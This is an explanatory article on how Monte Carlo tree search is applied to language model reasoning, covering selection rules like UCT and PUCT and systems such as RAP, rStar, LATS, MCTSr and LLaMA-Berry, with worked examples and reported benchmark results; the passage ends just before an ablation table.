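# Monte Carlo tree search for language model reasoning: how it works and what its nodes represent

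## Monte Carlo tree search and what changes when the moves are text

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for choosing among sequences of decisions when there are too many to try them all. Computer scientists developed it for board games, especially Go, where a program must choose each move before the game's result shows whether it was good. The method gradually grows a tree of possible continuations, estimates the value of each branch by sampling what might follow, and spends most of its effort on the branches that have done well so far. Since 2023, researchers have also used it with large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The search runs while the model answers a question and does not change the trained model. The model writes several lines of reasoning instead of the usual one, and the search scores them.

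Sampling is necessary because games like chess and Go have too many possible move sequences to search them all. A game with b legal moves per position that lasts d moves has roughly b^d possible sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo, puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, and b at about 250 and d at about 150 for Go. That makes about 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go. A program can reduce the depth of the search by stopping at some position and estimating who is ahead, or reduce its breadth by trying only some of the moves.

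Chess programs traditionally relied on minimax, a search that looks as far ahead as it can and assumes that each side picks its best reply. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that generations of researchers learned to make such a search try every move, since one that looks harmless may lead to an attack many moves later. MCTS deliberately skips moves, and in Go it worked much better than minimax. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), calculated that a search that can ignore half the moves at each of D levels does (1/2)^D of the work, which is about a thousandth at ten levels. The difficulty is deciding which moves to ignore before examining them.

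### The four phases

Each node of the tree represents a position and stores two statistics. The visit count N is the number of times the search has passed through the node, and the value Q is the search's current estimate of how good the node is, usually the average of the results seen below it. The tree starts with only the root, the position in which the program has to move. The program then repeats a cycle of four phases until its time runs out, and each pass through the cycle is called an iteration.

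In the selection phase, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the best selection score until it reaches a node with untried moves. Expansion adds a child for one or more of those moves. Simulation estimates the new node's value. In the classic version, the program plays from there to the end of the game with random or quickly chosen moves and records who won. This is called a rollout, though many papers use that word for the whole iteration. Backpropagation, which is unrelated to the neural network training procedure of the same name, then carries the result back up the path to the root. At each node on the path, the program adds one to the visit count and updates the average value. For example, a node with value 0.7 after 7 visits has a total of 4.9. A loss, scored 0, lowers its value to 4.9/8, or about 0.61, while a win, scored 1, raises it to 5.9/8, or about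 0.74.

When time runs out, the program uses the tree to choose a move. AlphaGo played the root move with the most visits, while Kocsis and Szepesvári's version returned the one with the highest average reward. The two methods usually agree. When they differ, the most-visited move is the more cautious choice, because a high average over a few visits may be luck.

Monte Carlo tree search got its name and basic design in 2006. Game programmers already knew how to judge a position by averaging the results of many random continuations, which suited Go because nobody had managed to write a good fixed formula for scoring a Go position. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom combined this averaging with a tree that grew with every simulated game. Earlier programs had permanently discarded moves that looked bad. Coulom thought this was dangerous in a tree,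 because a move can look bad until the search finds a strong follow-up, so his program, Crazy Stone, simulated weak-looking moves less often but never stopped simulating them entirely. Crazy Stone won a small tournament on the 9×9 board, though Coulom thought luck was probably one of the main factors. In 100-game matches, it won 61% of its games against Indigo, a rival program that also used random games, and between 25% and 36% against the conventional program GNU Go, doing better when it had more time.

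Coulom also measured the error that averaging introduces. A node's average includes the results of its bad moves, so it understates what a good player could get from the position. The value of the best child overstates it, because after few simulations the best-looking child is often just the luckiest. With 128 simulations, the average was about 3 points of Go score too low and the best-child value was 37 points too high. The best-child value became the more accurate of the two only after tens of thousands of simulations.

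### Choosing a branch: UCT and PUCT

Selection has to settle a conflict. The program should return to branches that look good, to measure them precisely, and it should also try branches that look bad, in case a few unlucky results have misled it. Kocsis and Szepesvári borrowed their solution from the mathematics of gambling machines, where a player with several machines of unknown payout must decide which to play next. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), treats every node as such a player and every child as a machine. It picks the child with the highest score

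$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where Q is the child's value, n is the child's visit count, N is the parent's visit count, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that the designer sets. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the search visits the child, and it creeps up whenever the search goes to a sibling instead, so no child stays neglected forever.

Suppose a parent has 10 visits and two children. Child A has value 0.7 after 7 visits, and child B has value 0.5 after 3. With c = 1, A scores 0.7 + √(ln 10/7), about 1.27, and B scores 0.5 + √(ln 10/3), about 1.38. The search picks B despite its lower value because B has had fewer visits. With c = 0.5, the scores are about 0.99 and 0.94, so the search picks A. The two scores are equal when c is about 0.66, and the search picks B for any larger c.

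If c = 1 and the visit to B ends in a loss, B's value falls to 1.5/4, or 0.375. On the next pass the search selects A, which scores about 1.29 to B's 1.15. If the visit had ended in a win, B's value would have risen to 0.625 and the search would have selected B again.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems of limited length with rewards between 0 and 1, UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of iterations grows. In their tests on random game trees, UCT found the right move after evaluating about as many positions as alpha-beta, the standard efficient form of minimax, while plain sampling that spread its tries evenly levelled off at a significant error rate. They also noted that UCT does no better than unselective sampling if the search rarely returns to the same states, because its advantage comes from using what earlier visits found there.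 This limit matters a good deal for text.

UCT knows nothing about a move until it has tried it. AlphaGo improved on this with a policy network, a neural network that learned from expert games to predict which moves a strong player would consider. Its predictions went into the bonus, so the search looked at plausible moves first. AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), used a rule of the same kind, known as PUCT:

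$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here P is the probability that the network gives to the move before any search, and the other symbols mean what they did in UCT. If the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, then with c = 1 child A scores about 1.02 and B about 0.66. If the probabilities are swapped, B scores about 1.13 and A about 0.78. The network's probabilities can thus outweigh the search results when visits are few, but their influence shrinks as visits accumulate.

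AlphaGo also changed the simulation phase. It scored each new position by combining the result of a fast rollout with the estimate of a value network, which predicts the winner directly from the board. An even mixture of the two won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one. AlphaZero dropped rollouts and used only the network's estimate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, and lost none of their 100 games. MCTS appealed to people working with language models, where every position takes a lot of computation, because a well-guided search can succeed with about a thousandth of the positions.

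### What differs when the moves are text

In a search over text, the root is the question and a move is a piece of writing. The most obvious problem is the number of possible moves. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, while a 100-token passage drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions. Nearly all of them are gibberish that no model would write, but the sensible ones are still too many to try. UCT usually tries every child of a node once before comparing any, so it would keep adding children to the root and never get past the first level. Designers therefore cap the number of children per node. The search can then choose only among the continuations that the model happened to produce, and if none of them contains the right idea, no selection rule will find it.

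The capped list also tends to contain repeats. Two Go moves are either the same or different, but a model asked for four next steps may write one step in four wordings. Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, found that this produced many unnecessary subtrees. Their system, AlphaLLM, groups near-identical continuations, either by counting the edits that separate two texts or by asking a language model to compare them. It also gives more children to nodes where the choice of next step seems to affect the value more.

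Text also lacks rules for scoring a result. The rules of Go determine who won, so even a rollout of random moves gives a definite result. When a language model plays out a maths solution, it reaches an answer, but the search can't check it against the correct one, because if that were known the search would be unnecessary. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes the feedback available for language as sparse, subjective and delayed. Code is a partial exception, since it can be run against tests. Elsewhere the score has to come from a trained scoring model, from agreement among several answers, or from the language model's evaluation of its own work. A wrong score does more harm here than in a simple ranking, because selection sends later iterations towards whatever scored well.

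*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, lists MCTS among its failed attempts. The researchers split answers into smaller parts and searched over them, hoping to train the model on what the search found. They attributed the failure to a search space exponentially larger than that of chess and to the difficulty of training a value model fine-grained enough to guide each step. They failed to get repeated self-improvement through search, but accepted that MCTS can help at answering time when a good value model already exists.

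Text is easier to search than a game in some ways. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that the next state is just the old text plus the new. The same addition to the same text therefore always leads to the same state. The program needs no model of how the world will react, and it can return to any earlier node by giving the language model the text stored there. The drawback is that each state includes all the text that led to it. Two branches may reach the same equation through different wording and still count as different states, so the search does not pool what it learned about them unless it uses something like AlphaLLM's grouping.

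Tree search over text also has no opponent. In Go, a good result for one player is bad for the other, so values change sign from level to level of the tree. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for language models as a single-agent search for a good sequence of steps. Scores pass up the tree without changing sign, and one correct path is enough. This weakens the case for averaging the scores below a node, because the writer of a proof can leave out a weak continuation that an opponent in a game might be able to force.

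Each move also takes far more computation when it is text. AlphaGo's rollout policy picked a move in 2 microseconds, and the Go program Pachi, one of AlphaGo's test opponents, ran 100,000 simulations for each move it played. A language model has to run a very large network once for every token. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a single tree with full rollouts took up to 20 million tokens, about $100 and as much as half an hour. Prices have changed since, and that experiment used rollouts more heavily than most. Still, Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey lists 16 to 128 iterations per problem as typical for mathematics, and a proof about what happens as iterations go to infinity offers little assurance with so few.

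With so few visits, the exploration bonus can easily outweigh the values. The search in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* kept backtracking, even out of states with the maximum estimated value of 1.0. The researchers suspected the bonus was the cause, but tuning it would have taken too much compute. They also tried a search that needs less compute and goes straight to the state with the highest estimated value. UCT can cause this kind of backtracking when, for example, a parent has 6 visits, 5 to a child with a value of 1.0 and 1 to a child with a value of 0.4. With c = 1, the first child scores about 1.60 and the second about 1.74, so the search visits the second child next.

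### The cheaper methods that search must beat

The extra computation in tree search is justified only if it improves on much simpler ways of using the same model. The simplest is greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at each step and so gives the same answer every time, apart from small computational noise. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers, all in a single pass, using either greedy decoding or some randomness in the choice of tokens. Either way, the model follows one path, and an early mistake stays in the text that later steps build on.

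Because a language model samples its text randomly, it can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency samples many separate chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. If five attempts end in 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, it returns 12, without judging any of the reasoning. Best-of-N also samples N separate answers, but it has a scorer rate each one and returns the top-rated. Here it would return 15 if that solution scored highest. This helps if 15 is right, but the scorer may also have overrated a confident mistake.

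Voting on sampled answers and picking one with a scorer both work without a tree. The attempts are independent, so they can all run at once, while MCTS has to wait for one iteration's score before it can choose where to search next. A search that uses as many tokens as 32 full answers should therefore be compared with 32 sampled answers and a vote or a scorer. Beating one greedy answer shows much less. Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, builds a tree but is not MCTS. It has the model propose and rate several next steps and explores them in a fixed order, such as level by level, without visit counts or averages that build up over repeated passes.

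In a board game, each MCTS node is a position on the board. With text, the designer has to choose what a node represents. It can be a partial solution, with each child adding one reasoning step, as in the early system RAP, or a complete answer that each child rewrites, as in MCT Self-Refine.

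## Trees in which each node is a reasoning step

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), an early system that searches a step tree, or tree of partial solutions. Later researchers often compare their own systems with RAP as a baseline.

### RAP: one model proposes steps and predicts their results

A chess program can compute the board position after any move because the rules determine it. Hao and colleagues argued that language models reason badly partly because they lack an equivalent and write a step without working out the situation it creates. RAP prompts a language model for the next action, then prompts the same model to predict the state that action leads to. A chain of thought for a block-moving puzzle is just a list of actions, such as picking up the red block and stacking it on the yellow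 one. RAP adds a description of the blocks after every action.

States and actions differ from task to task. In Blocksworld, a standard planning test, the goal is to rearrange a few coloured blocks into given stacks. The state describes which block sits on which, and an action picks up, puts down, stacks or unstacks one block. The program lists the legal actions from the rules of the puzzle, and the language model predicts how the chosen action changes the state. For maths word problems, the state is the set of values found so far, and an action is a sub-question that the model both asks and answers. For logic puzzles, the state is a single fact, such as "Sally is an insect". An action picks a rule from a given list, such as "Each insect is six-legged", and the model derives the next fact, that Sally is six-legged.

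When the state is explicit, the program can leave earlier steps out of the prompt. For example, when RAP scores a late move in Blocksworld, it shows the model only the current arrangement of blocks, presented as the start of a new, shorter puzzle.

RAP searches the tree with UCT and, for maths problems, samples a fixed number of sub-questions at each node. It also gives each unvisited child a quick provisional score, so it can compare children without visiting them all first. This matters when the search has only ten or twenty iterations. Each iteration continues to a final answer, and the scores collected along the path update the values of the nodes on it.

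The results date from 2023, and the models were far weaker than current ones. Hao and colleagues mostly used LLaMA-33B, an open 33-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their first Blocksworld test had 201 problems with at most five blocks. Of these, 30 needed two moves, 57 needed four and 114 needed six.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
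| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought, any of 10 plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Over all 201 problems, RAP with 20 iterations solved 64%. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved about 48% with chain of thought, so Hao and colleagues report a 33% relative gain for the smaller model. Nearly all of that gain came from the shorter problems, since the two were almost level at six moves. RAP also had help that GPT-4 did not get. Its program offered only legal moves, and its score for each state counted how many of the goal's conditions the blocks already met, with a very large bonus for meeting all of them. Unless the model had mispredicted the blocks' positions, the search could recognise a solution as soon as it reached one, which is possible for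 few problems outside puzzles.

The gain was smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. LLaMA-33B answered 29.4% correctly with one chain of thought and 46.8% with self-consistency over ten samples. RAP reached 48.6% with ten iterations and 51.6% when it combined the answers from all of them, though ten iterations generate more text than ten sampled answers. A single iteration already scored 40.0%, so more than half of the gain from 29.4% to 48.6% came from sampling several sub-questions at each level and taking the best-scoring one, before the search had returned to any node.

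PrOntoQA is a set of logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. On 500 puzzles with proofs of three to five steps, RAP got the true-or-false answer right 94.2% of the time, against 89.8% for self-consistency with as many samples as RAP had iterations. RAP's whole proof was correct in 78.8% of cases, against 64.8% for a single chain of thought. The proof score is more informative because a wrong proof can still lead to the right answer when there are only two choices.

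### A small step tree

Take an invented problem. Pens come in packs of 12 for $9, and Mara needs 40 pens. How much does she pay? A search might produce this tree:

```
Question
└─ A: 40 / 12 = 3.33 packs
   ├─ A1: round up to 4 packs, 4 × 9 = $36
   └─ A2: 3.33 × 9 = $30
```

Step A is correct, and so is the arithmetic in both children, but A2 is wrong because the shop sells only whole packs. A chain of thought that takes the A2 route ends at $30, and its correct first step is lost. The tree keeps step A, so the search can return to it and sample another continuation.

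Suppose a scorer always gives 0.9 to the $36 solution and 0.3 to the $30 one. After one visit to each child, A has a value of 0.6. With c = 1 in the UCT formula, the next three visits to A all go to A1, which raises A's value to 0.78. By the sixth visit, A2's exploration bonus has grown enough to give it the higher UCT score, about 1.57 to 1.53. The search visits A2, and A's value drops to 0.70.

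The value of a step therefore depends on what the model tends to write after it. If the search had sampled only A2, the correct step A would have had a value of 0.3, and the search might have used its remaining visits on a different first step, such as "each pen costs $0.75". That step is also true, but the model is less likely to round up to whole packs after it, because the solution now counts pens and no longer mentions packs.

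### Where a step ends

The pens tree works because the division and the decision about rounding are in separate nodes. If the model had written "40/12 = 3.33, so she pays 3.33 × 9 = $30" as one step, the search could correct the mistake only by sampling that whole step again.

RAP divides the reasoning into sub-questions, which follow the logic of the problem, but the model can answer the same sub-question in different ways. For example, it might answer "How many packs must Mara buy?" with 4 or 3.33. RAP samples several answers and uses the share of the most common one as part of the step's score. Each sub-question still leads to only one child, so a less common answer gets no branch of its own. If most of the sampled answers are 3.33, the search has to reach the right answer through another sub-question.

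The simplest way to divide reasoning into steps is at line breaks. Even RAP relies on them, since its program stops the model at each new line. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) split maths and logic solutions into lines and treated each line as a node after removing exact repeats. They set the maximum depth by counting the lines in solutions the model had already written, which gave eight levels for GSM8K. For tasks with no obvious steps, they made every token a node. Tokens are easier to list than sentences because the search can consider the 50 most likely at each point, but the tree becomes far deeper.

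When each node is a line, the number of children per node matters a good deal in some tasks. Feng and colleagues tested this on Game24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24 and a bad first operation can make that impossible. One of their MCTS variants solved 43.8% of the puzzles with at most 6 children per node and 80.7% with 50. On GSM8K, the same variant did slightly worse with 10 children than with 6 (45.9% against 47.8%), because more searches reached their limit of 51,200 tokens without producing an answer.

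Other systems split the text after a fixed number of tokens or at a random position. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the methods used to build trees. The program does not need to interpret the text, but it can split an equation in the middle. A node that ends in "3.33 ×" is already part of a wrong solution, and all its children inherit the multiplication.

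#### Cutting where the model is uncertain

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 look for the point where the model itself hesitates. The usual measure is the entropy of the next token,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token v that the model could write next and p(v) is its probability. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, H is about 0.69. If it gives one of them 95% and the other 5%, H is about 0.20. In the pens problem, H would probably be low in the middle of "3.33" and higher just after it, where the solution can go on to round up or to multiply.

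*TreeRL* (2025) forks at the tokens with the highest uncertainty instead of running standard MCTS. Its measure of uncertainty is simpler than H. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token the model wrote, so a token with probability 0.9 scores 0.11 and one with probability 0.1 scores 2.30. TreeRL and several of the other recent systems use their trees to train the model, but searching at answering time also requires choosing where to fork.

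A model can also be uncertain about wording but confident in the reasoning. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) notes that entropy is often high at words like "the" and "it", where the model is choosing a sentence structure. It therefore adds a second test based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. The tree forks only where entropy is above one threshold and the importance of the most likely token is above another.

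Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in an example where the most uncertain tokens were "can" in one solution and "need" in another. The words did the same job, and the reasoning after them was identical. Their system, ROSE, multiplies entropy by a measure of how much the 20 likeliest tokens differ in meaning, and forks where the product is highest. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with these trees and tested it on four sets of competition maths problems. On average, at least one of eight sampled answers was correct for 55.75% of problems, compared with 50.62% after training with FR3E, an earlier system that forks by entropy alone. ROSE also rewards shorter solutions and sometimes starts a new solution from scratch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing forks differently.

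*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averages entropy over a stretch of text instead of relying on a single token. The model solves problems with outside tools, such as a program that runs calculations. After each tool reply, it writes a short window of new text. If the average entropy in that window exceeds the average in the preceding text by a set factor, the system opens a new node. Otherwise the model continues the current node.

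Paragraph breaks may be a good enough substitute for these methods. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), a paper on where to interrupt a model's reasoning and redirect it, measured entropy throughout failed attempts at problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Paragraph breaks made up only 2–3% of positions, but 18–35% of the most uncertain positions were within two tokens of one. Breaks are also easy to find, and cutting at one always leaves a complete paragraph before it, while a cut chosen by entropy may fall mid-sentence. However, most of the highly uncertain positions were inside paragraphs. Entropy just after a break may also be high partly because a new paragraph can open with many different words, a kind of uncertainty that Entropy-Tree and ROSE try to filter out.

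### Near-duplicate children and rStar's menu of actions

A well-placed cut lets the search try something different, but the model may still write near-identical children, the problem that led AlphaLLM to group them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran a tree search on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 20 candidates and sampling 20 children for each node. A separate model turned each continuation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they compared continuations from the same node by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Most pairs scored above 0.95.

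That figure alone is weak evidence, because any two solutions to the same problem share their subject and many of their numbers. Stronger evidence is that nodes with more similar continuations also led to fewer distinct final answers, with a correlation close to −0.5. Huang and colleagues respond by sampling fewer children below nodes whose existing children are alike, which cut token use by up to 90% at similar accuracy but does not add new ideas to the search.

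Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, designed rStar to make child nodes more varied. Earlier systems each used a single kind of action, which was generating a sub-question in RAP and generating the next step in others. rStar uses five kinds of action, each with its own prompt.

| Action | What the prompt asks for | A possible result for the pens problem |
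|---|---|---|
| One step | The next single thought | "40/12 = 3.33" |
| Remaining steps | Everything up to the final answer | The whole calculation, ending in $36 or $30 |
| Sub-question | The next sub-question and its answer | "How many packs must she buy? 3.33" |
| Answer again | A new, more careful answer to the last sub-question | "Three packs hold only 36 pens, so she needs 4" |
| Rephrase | The question again, with every condition listed | "Pens come in packs of 12. A pack costs $9. Mara needs 40 pens." |

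The search can answer a sub-question again only after first answering it, and it can rephrase only right after the original question. At each level, it can add up to five single steps and five sub-questions, but only one child of every other type. Qi and colleagues included rephrasing because many of the wrong solutions they examined came from misreading the question, for example by missing a condition.

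Varied prompts help because repeated sampling from one prompt draws on the same probabilities. If, in 90% of samples, the model follows "40/12 = 3.33" with "3.33 × 9" instead of rounding up, five samples will all contain the mistake 59% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, varies the samples but also makes nonsense more common. An instruction to list the conditions or to answer the sub-question again changes what the model is likely to write next, and may make rounding up the probable continuation.

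Qi and colleagues tested the menu of actions on 200 GSM8K questions with LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy was 70.5% with sub-questions only, which they treat as equivalent to RAP. It rose to 72.5% with rephrasing, 73.5% with answering again, 74.0% with the remaining-steps action and 75.0% with all five. The total gain is only nine questions, and some of the increments are one or two questions, so the test cannot show which actions matter.

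A larger comparison on GSM8K used 32 iterations and a majority vote over the answers. On the same model, rStar's search scored 74.4%, RAP scored 58.0%, and self-consistency with 128 samples scored 67.6%. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, RAP's accuracy stopped improving after about four iterations and then sometimes fell, while rStar and self-consistency kept improving. Qi and colleagues suggest that one reason is that RAP has only one kind of action.

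With the weaker LLaMA2-7B, rStar raised accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 63.9%, but its menu of actions accounts for only a small part of that gain. With a majority vote, the search reached 27.2%, slightly above RAP's 24.3%. The rest of the gain came from a second model that checked the answers.

### LATS: steps that act on the outside world

In RAP, if the model mispredicts a state, everything below that node builds on the error. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which gets the next state from the environment instead. It is designed for agents that use websites, search tools or code. A step can include a thought, an action such as clicking a link or running a program, and the resulting observation. A node holds the original task and the sequence of actions and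 observations so far, with thoughts counted as actions. The search selects a node with UCT, samples several actions and carries them out, and the language model scores each new node after seeing the real result. The search then continues one branch to its end, passes the outcome back up the tree and, if the attempt failed, has the model write a reflection on what went wrong for later attempts to use. Restoring a node's stored text does not undo an action in the outside world, such as sending an email, so Zhou and colleagues limit the method to tasks where the search can go back, for example by reopening a web page. With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. With GPT-3.5, it doubled the score of ReAct, an agent that alternates thoughts and actions without a tree, on a question-answering test. In the second test the environment had access to the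 correct answer, which makes search much easier than it would be in ordinary use.

### Deep trees

Step trees work less well as solutions get longer. Hao and colleagues ran RAP on all 602 Blocksworld problems with a larger model, Llama-2 70B, and ten iterations. In the harder of their two settings, where the examples in the prompt could be of any length, RAP solved 76% of the four-move problems and 74% of the six-move ones, but 48% at eight moves, 17% at ten and 9% at twelve. In the easier setting, where the examples needed the same number of moves as the problem, it solved only 32% at ten and twelve moves. Chain of thought did much worse throughout. On problems of eight or more moves, it solved at most 1% in the easier setting and 2% in the harder one.

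One cause is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.9 and never repairs a mistake, a six-step solution is right 53% of the time and a twelve-step solution 28%. The search also has too few visits to cover a deep tree. With five children per node, trying every child once takes five iterations per level, so 32 iterations reach only about six levels down, even if the search never returns to an earlier branch. The values near the bottom then rest on one visit each, although that is where distinguishing promising partial solutions from hopeless ones matters most.

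A trained value model can make up for some of this, because it scores a partial solution without waiting for the end. Feng and colleagues compared an AlphaZero-style search that used such a model with a simpler method that always moved to the child with the highest value. On GSM8K, with trees of up to eight levels, the two were about equal (51.9% for the search and 52.5% for the simpler method). The search did better on logic puzzles with up to 15 levels (99.4% against 94.4%) and on chess endgames with up to 50 levels (96.9% against 67.8%). Sampling separate answers and choosing with a trained scorer matched the search on GSM8K, but won 73.8% of the endgames for about the same number of tokens. Feng and colleagues set the exploration bonus to zero for chess, so the search's advantage there came from looking ahead and passing scores back up the tree rather than from extra visits to neglected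 branches.

Their deepest trees had 64 levels, but each level was a single token, so a whole tree covered two or three sentences. Current reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. At the rate of paragraph breaks that *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* measured, a 10,000-token solution would contain 200 to 300 breaks, and a tree with a node for every paragraph would be far deeper than any of these. The entropy rule of Zhang and colleagues can reduce the depth, because a larger factor makes it start new nodes less often. But each node then holds more text, so a mistake is more likely to fall inside a node, where the search cannot branch.

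## Trees in which each node is a complete answer

A step tree gets deeper as solutions get longer. The search can avoid this by storing a complete answer in every node. Each child is then the model's attempt to improve its parent's answer, so a 10,000-token solution takes up a single node and the depth of the tree is the number of revisions. However, the search can no longer keep the good first half of a solution and sample a new second half. It has to rely on the model to copy the good half into the next version.

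The step from one node to the next comes from self-refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. On its own, self-refine produces a single sequence of answers, each replacing the one before.

### How MCT Self-Refine builds its tree

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put this process inside a tree search in *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine*. They called the method MCT Self-Refine (MCTSr) and tested it on maths problems with LLaMA3-8B, one of the small models Qi and colleagues used for rStar.

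The root of the tree is either the model's ordinary first attempt or a dummy reply such as "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues include the dummy reply as an option intended to reduce overfitting, presumably because a model that sees its own first attempt tends to stay close to it.

In each iteration, the search selects an existing answer and the model writes a critique of it. The critique prompt describes the answer as weak and instructs the model to find every flaw. The model is then prompted to rewrite the answer using the critique, setting out its reasoning, a verification and the final answer. The new version becomes a child of the original. The same model grades it, and the program passes the grade up the tree. MCTSr needs no rollouts, because every node already contains a final answer. The search stops after a set number of iterations, or earlier if the tree reaches a maximum depth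 or new versions stop improving. It can return the highest-valued answer from anywhere in the tree.

In the pens problem, the first answer might be 3.33 packs at $9 each, for a total of $30. In its critique, the model notes that packs cannot be split, so it rounds up to 4 packs in the rewrite and gets $36. A step tree could have reached $36 just by resampling one step. In MCTSr, the model has to find the mistake and then rewrite the whole solution, including the correct division.

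### Which answer to rewrite next

In a board game, a node is fully expanded when every legal move has a child. An answer has no fixed set of possible children, because the model can always critique and rewrite it again. MCTSr therefore treats an answer as fully expanded only when it has reached a preset number of children and at least one of them has a higher value than the answer itself. Until then, the search can rewrite it further.

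The preset number of rewrites is thus a minimum. If it is two, an answer with one good rewrite still gets a second, in case that one is better. An answer with two bad rewrites stays open and may get a third and a fourth, because no rewrite has improved on it yet. This suits a wrong answer that is hard to fix. But a correct answer with a high value may never close, so the search can keep using iterations on an answer that needs no improvement. The exploration bonus limits this, since it shrinks with every visit.

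MCTSr also selects an answer to rewrite without walking down from the root. It calculates a UCT score for every open answer, whatever its depth, and rewrites one with a high score. Zhang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the model rewrites from the question, the current answer and the critique, so earlier versions make no difference, unlike the earlier steps in a step tree.

The pooled list helps when a good answer has a poor parent. In the pens tree, the $36 answer is below the $30 answer. A search that started at the root would have to select the $30 branch before it could reach the $36 answer, and it might instead select another branch whose top answer looked better. The pooled list lets the search compare the $36 answer directly with every other open answer.

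However, UCT's bonus was designed for comparing siblings, which share their parent's visit count. Answers in the pooled list have different parents, so their bonuses use different parent counts, and Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof does not cover this kind of selection. MCTSr is closer to a ranked list of drafts than to the search in a Go program, although the tree still determines which answers affect one another's values.

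### A critique that spoils a correct answer

Suppose the search now selects the $36 answer. The prompt tells the model that this answer is weak and asks for flaws, so the model objects that Mara needs only 40 pens but is charged for 48. It then rewrites the answer, pricing each pen at $0.75, and gets $30 again.

```
A: 3.33 packs, 3.33 × 9 = $30
│  critique: packs cannot be split
└─ B: 4 packs, 4 × 9 = $36
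   │  critique: she pays for 48 pens but needs 40
   └─ C: 40 × 0.75 = $30
```

Plain self-refine would now have only version C, and another critique might not lead back to $36. The tree still has all three versions. Suppose MCTSr, which grades answers from −100 to 100, gives A 20, B 80 and C 30. The program averages B's grade with that of its best rewrite, C, which gives B a value of 55, still above C's 30. The search can return B at the end or rewrite it again using a new critique, which might be more useful.

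Keeping B helps only if the scorer grades it above C. If the model grades C higher because of the price per pen, the search will return $30 and will probably use its next iterations to improve C.

### LLaMA-Berry

*LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of this construction. Its nodes are whole solutions, the language model criticises and rewrites them, and the rule for closing a node is the same, with the number of children set to two. The main change is that a separately trained model, instead of the language model itself, judges the solutions by comparing them in pairs. The program then combines these comparisons into a ranking.

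One example comes from GSM8K. Lee runs the 400-metre hurdles in 38 seconds, which is two seconds faster than Gerald used to run them, and Gerald has since improved by 10%. The model's first solution for Gerald's new time correctly put his old time at 40 seconds and the improvement at 4 seconds, but then added them and got 44. The critique included complaints about an unclear explanation and too little mathematical notation, but it also redid the last step as 40 − 4 = 36. The rewrite gave 36, the benchmark's answer. The useful part of the critique was the recalculation, since the complaints about presentation could hardly have fixed the sum. This suggests that a model needs much the same ability to write a good critique as to solve the problem.

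To simplify the problem, LLaMA-Berry also assumes that criticising and rewriting a given solution always produces the same new solution. The value of rewriting a solution is then just the value of the new solution, and the search need not average over the many rewrites the model could have produced. The assumption can't be literally true of the system. If it were, the second child of every node would be a copy of the first, and there would be no reason to allow two. In practice, the model samples its text, so each child is one of many possible rewrites, and a single bad rewrite is weak evidence that the solution wasn't worth revising.

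Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B as the model. The results are below. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

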